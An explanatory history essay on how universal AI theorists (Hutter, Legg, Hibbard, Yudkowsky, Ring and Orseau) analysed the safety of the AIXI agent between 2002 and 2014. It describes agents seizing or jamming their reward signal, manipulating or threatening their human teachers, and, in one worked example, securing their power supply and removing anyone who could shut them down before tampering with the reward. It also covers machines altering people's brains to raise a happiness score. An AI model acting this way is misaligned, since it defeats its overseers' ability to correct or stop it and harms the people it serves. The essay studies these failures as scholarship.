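# How universal AI theorists turned AI safety into mathematics, 2002–2014

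## What is a universal agent, and who asked whether it would be safe?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a machine that can learn to act well in any surroundings that a computer program could describe. It begins with no particular knowledge, tries actions, records the results, and at every step picks the action with the highest expected reward based on the whole record. Marcus Hutter published the best-known universal agent in 2000 and named it AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's starting beliefs. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a mathematical definition of a perfect learner and planner. Between 2002 and 2014, a handful of them asked how such a machine would go wrong, and because the machine was a formula, they could settle some of their questions by proof.

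Several of them worked at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter was there when he set out his theory at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), and by 2007 he had moved to the Australian National University in Canberra. Shane Legg was at IDSIA when he and Hutter published *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and in 2011 he listed his affiliation as a company called DeepMind Technologies. Jürgen Schmidhuber, also of IDSIA, designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Mark Ring wrote *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* at IDSIA in 2011 with Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech, a Paris school of agricultural and life sciences. Daniel Dewey published a paper that same year on problems with rewards and on agents that learn what to value. Bill Hibbard worked at the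 Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison when he wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Most of the other papers appeared at the yearly conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which began in 2008 for people who wanted machines with broad abilities and not just skill at one task.

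### The loop and the recursion

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent outputs an action *a* from a finite set A, and the environment returns an observation *o* from a finite set O. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and, before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, and the observation is the fallen coins and the winnings. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, but a player who keeps a record will notice if they are biased and change the guess.

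That record of every action and observation so far, in order, is the history, written *h*. Its length in steps is |*h*|, and *hao* is *h* followed by one more action and one more observation. The agent keeps the full history instead of a summary such as "the current state of the board", so the theory can handle environments in which something from the distant past suddenly matters.

Ring and Orseau describe an agent completely by its two sets A and O and three further ingredients. The utility function *u* assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and it alone fixes what the agent pursues. The horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) sets how much utility at step *k* counts for an agent that is choosing at step *t*. The prior ρ assigns a weight to each program that might be the environment. Out of these comes the rule for choosing the next action:

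```
(1)  next action = the a with the largest v_t(ha),   where t = |h| + 1
(2)  v_t(ha)     = sum over all o of  ρ(o | ha) · v_t(hao)
(3)  v_t(h)      = w(t, |h|) · u(h)  +  max over a of  v_t(ha)
```

In line 1, the agent picks the action with the highest value. Line 2 gives the value of an action, which is the average value of the histories that could result, weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to each. Line 3 gives the value of each history, which is the utility at that step, scaled by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action. That action's value is calculated with line 2 again, and the process repeats one step deeper each time until the horizon function falls to zero. The step *t* stays fixed throughout because the agent evaluates the whole future from the present.

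The result is a tree of possible futures in which the agent maximises over its own actions and averages over the observations the environment might return. Ten actions, ten observations and a lookahead of ten steps already give 10²⁰ branches.

The lookahead is necessary, though. In Hutter's example, an agent playing chess gets a reward only at the end of each game it wins. If it cares only about its immediate reward, it has nothing to guide its choices until the last move, and it plays terribly.

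### Reward as a part of what the agent observes

So far *u* can be anything. For example, it could be 1 when the agent reaches some goal and 0 otherwise. Hutter split each observation into a plain part and a reward *r* between 0 and 1, as is done in reinforcement learning, and let *u*(*h*) be the latest *r*.

Legg and Hutter explain why they use a reward signal to give the agent its goal. An agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal. Explaining the goal in language would require an agent that already understands language, which is too much to assume. A signal that indicates how good the agent's situation is requires almost nothing of the agent, and trainers teach animals the same way, with treats. The agent always maximises reward, but the environment can reward any task, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Hutter wrote that humans would eventually give the rewards, since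 "we (humans) will be the environment" and we want to dictate what counts as good.

### The universal prior

The recursion still needs ρ, the part that makes the agent universal. Many programs fit any finite record. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

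In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff expressed that preference mathematically. If a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads coin flips as its input, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ. This is the program's weight, so each extra bit halves it. The universal prior ξ assigns a history the total weight of all programs that output its observations when given its actions. AIXI is the recursion above with ξ in place of ρ and reward in place of *u*.

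A case with only two candidate programs shows the machinery at work. Program 1 is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8; program 2 is 5 bits long and has weight 1/32. Scaled so that they add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose action A pays 1 if program 1 is the true environment and 0 if program 2 is, while action B pays 0.5 either way. Looking one step ahead, the agent computes

```
A:  0.8 × 1   + 0.2 × 0   = 0.8
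B:  0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5
```

and takes A. Now suppose the reward that comes back is 0. Program 1 predicted a 1, so it no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum. All the weight passes to program 2, A is now worth 0 and B is worth 0.5, and the agent switches to B. Learning, in this theory, is nothing more than the striking out of programs that the record contradicts.

If program 1 has 4 bits and program 2 has 3, their weights become 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that looks one step ahead then takes the safe action B, because its reward of 0.5 exceeds A's expected reward of 1/3. An agent that looks three steps ahead starts with A. With probability 1/3, it finds that A gives a reward and collects 3 in total. With probability 2/3, it finds that A gives nothing and switches to B, collecting 0.5 twice. The average total is 5/3, compared with 3/2 for choosing B every time. The agent explores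 without being told to, accepting a likely loss on the first step because its calculation includes the later benefit of learning what A does.

### What Hutter proved, and what he only claimed

Hutter's firmest result is that if some computable probability distribution governs the environment, ξ's predictions of what the environment will do next converge to the true probabilities with probability one. For plain sequence prediction, where the predictor only watches, Solomonoff had already shown that the total squared error over an infinite sequence stays below about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment, plus a constant.

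Good prediction does not guarantee good action, because an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. Hutter showed this with an example he called HeavenHell, in which there are two possible worlds and the agent starts by choosing action A or action B. In one world, A leads to reward 1 forever and B to reward 0 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses, and it cannot undo the choice. Whichever action it picks, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two worlds, so no agent, including AIXI, can come close to the best possible result in every environment.

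He therefore fell back on weaker guarantees. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. A Pareto optimal agent can still be bad at most things people care about. Hibbard observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car run by an AIXI that had not yet learned anything, since a system with built-in knowledge of roads would do better on Earth, though worse elsewhere. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and Jan Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, even one that does nothing, so the guarantee does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. The class is so wide that every policy does better than any given rival in some environment. The paper also gives examples of bad universal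 priors, which undercuts Hutter's earlier view that the choice of reference computer was a detail.

Hutter's 2003 text presents the stronger statement, that AIXI is universally optimal, as a "claim", with the words "we expect". No one disputes that AIXI's policy has the highest possible expected reward when ξ supplies the probabilities, and this is enough for the safety arguments. As Hibbard pointed out, Ring and Orseau's reasoning about self-deceiving agents works for any prior ρ, however the agent computes it. The reasoning requires only an agent that follows the three lines, so it would hold even if all the optimality theorems failed.

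### Why no computer can run it

Evaluating ξ would require finding every program that reproduces the history. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will run forever without producing the next output. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI was at least computable in the limit, meaning that some procedure could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that by default it is not, although a relaxed version that may choose any action within a small margin ε of the best is computable in the limit.

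Hutter also built a finite substitute, AIXI*tl*. It searches through all mathematical proofs up to some length and keeps the programs of at most *l* bits that it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each step it runs each of these programs for *t* units of time and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest reward estimate. The construction shows that the problem has a computable solution if it has one at all, but each step takes on the order of *t* · 2ˡ units of time. For 100-bit programs the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰, and the search through proofs takes additional time.

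### A measure of intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned the theory around and used it as a yardstick. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula is

```
Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of  2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
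```

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ (Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1), and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count the most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores close to nothing because it earns reward in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher. AIXI scores highest more or less by design, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering in which AIXI ranks first. K is also uncomputable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) looks for a practical test that comes close to the measure. The weighting remains the contested part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*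 (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Legg and Hutter defend the weights by pointing out that IQ tests also reward the simplest pattern, which shows that people value simplicity but not that the environments an agent will meet are simple. A high Υ means only that the agent is good at getting rewards, whether or not they stand for anything worth having.

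### The agent outside the world, and the rat with the wire

Hutter modeled the agent and its environment as two computers connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other for the agent to read. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The model assumes that nothing in the environment can damage, slow down or rewrite the agent. It also assumes that the reward arrives exactly as the environment wrote it, with no sensor, cable or human supervisor in between. Ring and Orseau call the first assumption strong and unrealistic. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and a real reward has to travel through other objects, which the agent may be able to move.

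An experiment on rats gave the standard picture of what can follow. James Olds had implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to give it brief shocks as it wandered about an open space. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). He and Peter Milner then let the rat switch on the current itself, and it did so energetically and without stopping, according to the review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. The review says the electrode's tip was probably in or near the septal area, a region deep in the brain. Olds and Milner reported the work in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Another review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, adds that rats choose such stimulation over food and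 water.

The word "wireheading" seems to come from fiction, though Hibbard traces it to these rats, which supplied the idea. A dictionary of hacker slang lists *wirehead* as probably derived from science-fiction slang for a person addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain. In the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader reported finding the word in a 1973 Larry Niven story and only the idea in an earlier one, but nobody there settled who used it first.

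In work on AI, wireheading means getting reward by seizing its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Food normally makes a rat feel good because eating keeps it alive, and the wire delivers the feeling without the food. Reward can be separated from its purpose in the recursion too, because *u*(*h*) returns only the number *r* and has no term for whatever the designers hoped *r* would track. If the two-program case had a third action C that jammed the reward meter at 1 whichever program was true, the agent would take C, because C is worth 1 and A is worth 0.8. The agent would be working as defined, and more intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense would only help it find C sooner. Ring and Orseau later generalized C and called it the delusion box.

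## How did Bill Hibbard first propose to make super-intelligent machines safe, and why did he withdraw the idea?

In 2001, Hibbard published a proposal to make human happiness the reward for super-intelligent machines. It seems that a machine could not seize this reward without doing what its builders want, because its goal is the same as theirs. He revised the proposal several times and withdrew it in September 2012.

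### A machine that loves people

Hibbard set out the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a three-page column summarizing a book he was drafting. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and then machines with brains millions or billions of times larger than ours.

The familiar answer to that prospect was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Hibbard thought laws were the wrong tool because every law is ambiguous and takes judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to choose the machine's values. Anything that learns needs values that reinforce some behaviors and discourage others, and in humans those values are emotions. A machine whose primary emotion was love for all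 humans would have no reason to look for loopholes.

Hibbard proposed that engineers first make fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a more complex machine as its innate values, so that human happiness reinforced its behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and would treat the predictions as values too. In the notation of the previous section, *u*(*h*) would go up with each happy face or voice in the machine's observations.

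Hibbard foresaw some of the problems with his proposal. A machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he used a mother as his model, because she values each child and puts her energy where a child needs it. He also ruled out any value that served the machine's own interests, because people would be unable to follow its thoughts and so couldn't check how it settled conflicts between its interests and ours.

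### What changed by 2008

Hibbard's 2002 book, also called *Super-Intelligent Machines*, relied almost entirely on a machine's values to make it safe. He summarized the book in an exchange with Durant Schoon (2003), a member of the same mailing lists. The machine's learning and reasoning need only be accurate, he wrote, and its teachers should be well-adjusted people who pass the kind of screening given to those who control major weapons. He saw no need to control the machine's thoughts.

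Because the recognizer was hard-wired, it would keep looking for humans like those in its training even after technology had changed what humans were like. In a 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard replaced it with two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes as human. The other learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced only by human happiness as the first set currently recognizes it.

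He also adjusted how the machine would count happiness. It would give heavy weight to the long term, so that it would not cause misery later for the sake of pleasure now. Unhappiness would probably count for much more than happiness. Dead people could stay in the sum at the lowest possible value, so that the machine could not improve its score by killing miserable people.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (July 2005), Hibbard changed the target from happiness to long-term life satisfaction, arguing that people who chase immediate pleasure tend not to find happiness. A machine that is also rewarded for accurate predictions might take resources that people need and use them to run bigger simulations, so he allowed it to expand its computing only when it expected a net gain in human happiness.

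Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, then framed the proposal as a bargain. Anyone or anything that wants much more than normal human intelligence "must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". The rule covers enhanced humans as well as machines, which Hibbard had wanted from the start. A chapter of *Götterdämmerung* (2001), his online draft of the book, is titled "Super-Intelligent Humans Must Love All Humans".

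### The case for regulation

Hibbard did not expect anyone to build such a machine voluntarily. He thought that, left alone, corporations would build minds that valued profit, and governments would build minds that valued military and political power. This was his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit whose researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written guidelines for "Friendly AI", AI that reliably treats people well. Hibbard's first point in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) was that the guidelines overlooked politics. Yudkowsky had predicted in them that any rules Congress produced would be "completely unworkable".

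The argument moved to SL4, a mailing list for discussing the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would begin to grow very quickly. In a post there, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (26 May 2003), Hibbard listed three policies governments could adopt. They could prohibit AI, but he thought this technically impossible and politically unlikely, since people would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI would bring. They could leave it unregulated, which he thought would almost certainly end in an unsafe machine, because even well-meaning institutions would compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons. He chose the third policy, allowing AI but regulating it, as the least bad of the three.

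Hibbard answered several objections to regulation. He argued that projects that broke the rules would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down, while the government could fund a safe project as large as the Manhattan Project or larger. Regulators would not need to be cleverer than designers, because the designers would have to prove safety. He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate "a disturbing problem" and offered only the hope that democracies would spread and stay richer than their rivals.

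Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, and he conceded that regulation would come too late if the change was too fast for the public to react. He judged the probability of unsafe AI without regulation to be "close to 1.0", but he did not calculate it.

In later papers Hibbard also proposed public research money, so that regulated projects could stay ahead of illegal ones, and international treaties. He cited the bans on chemical and biological weapons as a precedent for banning intelligent weapons. In 2008 he argued that nobody would let private citizens experiment freely with nuclear weapons, and that the technologies of mind were "ultimately much more dangerous".

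Hibbard still put politics first in April 2012, in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). He worried less about a machine that fails to learn human values than about one that learns its rich and powerful owners' values perfectly and dominates everyone else for them. He thought nobody could slow AI down because too many groups had reasons to push it forward, including businesses replacing workers, investors looking for an edge, politicians gathering data on voters and militaries gathering it on battlefields. He wanted to put the effort into safety research and a public movement like those for consumer safety and arms control. Muehlhauser replied that slowing down would be very hard but not impossible, because a few researchers were doing the most promising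 work and some of them might change their minds. He was not sure whether the political or the technical problem was harder.

Hibbard's political worry does not depend on his technical proposal, because a machine would serve a small group best if it did exactly what it was built to do.

### Tiny mannequins, 2003

The technical dispute grew out of the political one. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to anyone who wanted AI regulated was to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied on 29 May 2003 that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, not on confidence that he knew how to regulate.

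Hibbard wanted regulators to require that machines value human happiness, which experts on human behavior would train them to recognize in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky then argued that a machine could satisfy this value with "euphoride", evidently a drug for producing bliss, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the design would look fine while the machine was too weak to replace people with mannequins, and then the machine would kill everyone. He wrote on the list that day that Congress could not be trusted to notice such a flaw because it "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture.

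Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that Yudkowsky had described a reflex rather than a mind. An intelligent machine builds a model of the world, he argued, and that model would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, which at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and a smile, and develops richer values as it learns. He also gave the example of his wife, saying he loved to hear happiness in her voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

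The example does not answer the objection. Hibbard wants many things for his wife besides the sound of her voice, so he would not accept a tape recording in her place. The machine has only the value its builders gave it. In the universal agent's recursion, improving the beliefs ρ leaves the utility function *u* unchanged. A machine with an excellent model of human life would distinguish mannequins from people, but it would also predict that mannequins increase its utility. Hibbard's reply about the mannequins requires intelligence to improve the machine's values, yet four days earlier he had written that "values and intelligence are independent", while arguing that a machine devoted to human happiness could have any level of intelligence.

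Yudkowsky's objection works against any value that a designer ties to something a machine can sense. Hibbard's better argument, made in passing, was that the Singularity Institute's alternative, a goal stated in words with no such tie, left designers free to interpret it however they wished.

### Smiley faces, 2006

In 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of two book chapters and asked for corrections. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, printed in 2008, quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. If a machine had such values and enough power, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

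He paired the quotation with a story about the US Army, which he retold in his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, warning that it might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then correctly sorted all 100 photos they had held back, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

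On 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed the Army's kind of network, that he had replaced the hard-wired recognizer in 2004, and that any super-intelligent machine would read human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

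Yudkowsky's reply of 6 June explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote real people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He would have preferred to use Hutter's AIXI, the only proposal rigorous enough that its author could not respond that his own algorithm would be different, but it took too much space to introduce. He also argued that a young machine has no power to make smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as "not a smile", and that by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

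On 7 June, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he expected reinforcement learning to produce a failure of intelligence, in which the machine never learns to do things well, or a failure of friendliness, in which it learns very well and harms people. Hibbard considered the tank network a failure of intelligence and therefore no threat. The smiley-face machine was highly intelligent except for one absurd gap, and he thought Yudkowsky's conclusion depended on that gap. He asked Yudkowsky to give a general argument if he had one, or at least to attack a strong version of the design, with recognition as good as a human's and the safeguards about death, averages and long-term happiness in place.

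Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 that he meant a failure of friendliness, which could happen without any gap in the machine's intelligence. In his argument, discriminating between two pictures means noticing that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing them bit by bit. Classifying them means deciding which belong together under a label, and the pictures do not contain that information. In one example, the training set has three human smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later the machine encounters new smiles, galaxies and tiny molecular smiley faces. One rule puts only the human smiles in the plus group, and another puts the smiley faces there too. Both rules fit every training example, and a more powerful machine with the same examples still could not tell from them which rule was intended.

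Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in *Magical Categories* with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. No realistic number of labelled examples can rule out all but one of these sorting rules. The learner chooses among the remaining rules by its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others. A universal agent prefers short programs, but the shortest rule that fits the examples may not be the one the trainer had in mind. Yudkowsky argued that people find the right answer obvious because they apply their own values to a new case without noticing.

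In his last reply, on 15 June, Hibbard agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own "recognize as accurately as any human". But he argued that people also learn words from a limited number of examples, and they agree well enough to understand one another. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people about what counts as a human would learn to agree, and no one thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. He also said he would intervene if someone set out to build the 2001 design.

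Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine rewarded for human agreement must also recognize agreement, and that it might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" So the 2004 design still has the recognition problem. But Yudkowsky showed only that the examples allow the wrong rule, not that a learner would choose it. That depends on the learner's bias, and neither man had specified a learner. Hibbard insisted that reinforcement learning was a framework with many possible algorithms, the best of them unknown. This made his proposal hard to refute, but it also left him unable to show that it worked.

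### The error that Hibbard granted

Hibbard retracted the proposal six years later in a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He wrote that the machine would maximize its reinforcement "by modifying humans" so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He called this a case of the general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in his 2005 book and Dewey in 2011. He said that his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which ties the machine's goals to a learned model of the world, superseded the proposal. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but declared it moot.

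Suppose the machine can raise people's average satisfaction to 0.7 by improving their lives, or to 1 by altering their brains so that anything satisfies them. It alters their brains, for the same reason that the agent in the previous section jammed the reward meter. The machine has not misclassified anything, because the altered people are human, they are satisfied, and they will say so for as long as they live. Hibbard's standing defense, that a super-intelligent machine would not make such a silly mistake, therefore does not apply.

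Hibbard's safeguards do not help either. Weighting the long term heavily gives the machine more reason to alter people permanently than temporarily. Giving extra weight to unhappiness means that it alters the unhappiest people first, and counting the dead as miserable only means that it keeps everyone alive to be altered. Relearning human categories by consensus fails once the machine has altered enough people to determine the consensus. Hibbard had introduced relearning to keep up with people as technology changed them, but in 2006 he does not seem to have asked what would happen if the machine itself changed them.

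The objection about modifying people defeats the proposal even if the machine recognizes happiness perfectly. The smiley-face objection is weaker because it also depends on an assumption about how the machine generalizes from its examples, so Hibbard was justified in separating the two.

Hibbard was less generous in crediting the stronger objection, versions of which Yudkowsky had raised twice. Yudkowsky's euphoride example of 2003 involved real people, whose happy faces would be real. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, he granted Hibbard a machine that knew exactly which human expressions count as smiles, and said that it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. That is cruder than adjusting someone's capacity for satisfaction, and Hibbard's later target, life satisfaction, would rule it out. But in both cases the machine changes the people instead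 of their circumstances because that is the easier way to raise its score. Yudkowsky made this point in a few lines, after a long argument about categories, the subject he and Hibbard had debated for years.

Hibbard may have partly accepted the objection before he wrote the retraction. In April 2012 he told Muehlhauser that rewards sent to an agent from its environment were not a reasonable model of how real agents judge outcomes, and that the papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau had demonstrated problems with them. He added that for years he had used "reinforcement learning" loosely, to mean any agent that maximizes the sum of its future utility. That definition covers every agent in the first section, including those with no reward signal, so he could give up the reward and keep the framework he had defended in 2006. He did not withdraw the case for regulation either, and wrote in the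 retraction that the 2001 column had been primarily about the political problem.

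## What did Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg say about the dangers of the machine they had defined?

When Hibbard gave up his proposal in 2012, he credited Hutter with describing the general problem seven years earlier. He credited Hutter again in a later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, for raising the possibility that an agent might corrupt the source of its rewards. Hutter's description is one paragraph near the end of his 300-page book on AIXI, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

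### One paragraph in 300 pages

The paragraph follows Hutter's discussion of a robot whose trainers reward it for doing a task. A broken robot does the task badly and gets less reward, so a robot that maximizes reward will also maintain itself, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. Hutter worries that its battery might run flat before it has learned that a flat battery means zero reward from then on. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in reflexes, or a protected childhood like a human's.

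He then raises a second problem, that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating" or threatening their human teachers. Hutter says this has "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. Where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thinks it would probably resist doing so, just as most people avoid hard drugs, because the long-term consequences are catastrophic.

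Hutter gives the problem little weight in the book. His web page for it describes the last chapter as "less technical remarks on various philosophical issues" and lists mortal robots among its topics, alongside free will, the Turing test and consciousness. He also offers cash prizes on the page for solving open problems. The largest, 100 to 500 euros, is for proving how quickly AIXI comes to perform well, and none is for problems involving manipulation or hacking.

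Hutter treated other defects of the theory more carefully than the hacking problem, for which he offered only the comparison with drugs. In one example, which he worked out with a formula, an agent earns nothing while it works, but √*l* days of work in a row entitle it to *l* days of holiday at a reward of 1 per day. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 days and resting for 100. The longer an agent lives, the longer it should put off the holiday, so an agent that lives forever works forever and earns nothing.

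That comparison holds only if hacking would kill the agent. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to live and earns 0.8 per step by doing its job. If it jams the reward meter at 1 and its battery dies 20 steps later, it collects 20 instead of 80, so it keeps working. But if it first spends 10 steps securing its power supply, still earning 0.8 per step, and then jams the meter, it collects 8 + 90 = 98. The threat of death therefore gives the agent a reason to prepare before it hacks, which includes dealing with anyone who might cut the power.

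### What Yudkowsky said Hutter had conceded

Yudkowsky drew a harsher conclusion, arguing informally before anyone had published a proof that AIXI would do whatever gave it the highest possible reward signal. The programs in AIXI's universal prior may represent the world as atoms, as people or as something no human would recognize, but only the rewards they output count toward its utility. The death of the person pressing the reward button is therefore a loss to AIXI only if it lowers the reward.

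In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter was a rare exception among AI designers. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had specified his agent, AIXI, so exactly that after some discussion with the Singularity Institute he realized it would kill its users and seize its reward button. A forum commenter emailed Hutter about this and posted his reply: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

Yudkowsky answered that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things", though he said his own memory might be wrong. The commenter had also asked Carl Shulman, who remembered overhearing such a conversation, but with Schmidhuber. The concession therefore rests on Yudkowsky's recollection. In print, Hutter had accepted that agents might manipulate and threaten people, but left open whether the agents would kill them.

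Yudkowsky also remembered Hutter proposing a remedy, a version of AIXI that discounted the future extremely steeply. It would stay in its box and press its button as long as it did not expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. Its horizon function, in the recursion of the first section, would fall almost to zero after five seconds, so a plan to get rid of people over several weeks would be worth almost nothing to it. But it would also be nearly useless, like the chess player who cares only about the next move. And it would take the drug at once, because the catastrophe that was supposed to deter it lies beyond its horizon. Hutter's argument that AIXI would resist hacking depends on a long horizon, so it does not apply to this version.

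### A speed explosion that nobody may notice

Hutter's email to the commenter also pointed to an article he had written that February, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012). It responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analyzed the idea that machines will design ever better machines. Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis but thought it left out what it would mean for intelligence, as opposed to speed, to explode.

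In 1985, Solomonoff had given the main argument for a speed explosion, a rapid growth in computing power. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The series adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Hutter expected physics to stop the process before then, but only after computers had become vastly faster than today's.

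Hutter doubted that a speed explosion would always produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in intelligence far beyond the human level. He pictured a society of software minds, perhaps scans of human brains, living in a simulated world. If the whole simulation runs faster, they notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can see out, the outside world appears to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds, each mind is as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, but Hutter saw no clear link between the size of a group and the quality of its decisions.

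Speeding up only the minds does more, since each can think longer about every observation. But they receive less information per unit of their own time, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of information.

People outside the simulation could not follow events any better. For a while they could record events and play them back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually their recording equipment could not keep up. Even a perfect record might not help, because a society short of memory has reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter compares the view from outside to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

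### Is there a most intelligent agent?

Hutter's theory suggests that intelligence has an upper limit. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Υ, the measure he and Legg had proposed, and no computer can reach that score. He compares this with games. A tic-tac-toe player can learn perfect play, and after that nobody can play more intelligently, however fast they think. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

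Intelligence that is approaching an upper limit can seem to explode if it is measured on a different scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1, the score for perfect play. If someone measures 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the number goes to infinity as the program nears perfection, although its play hardly changes in the last stretch. Hutter preferred the original scale, but he added that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

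He could not rule out that humans are already near the top of the scale, though he doubted it. The scale's upper limit would not protect humans from more intelligent machines, just as it does not protect dogs from people.

### Harm to humans, and the price of a life

*Can Intelligence Explode?* bluntly describes some harms. If the software society runs on a fixed amount of matter, outsiders merely stop understanding it. If it keeps turning more matter into computers, it competes with outsiders for resources. They can flee for a time, but the expansion could eventually approach the speed of light, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence".

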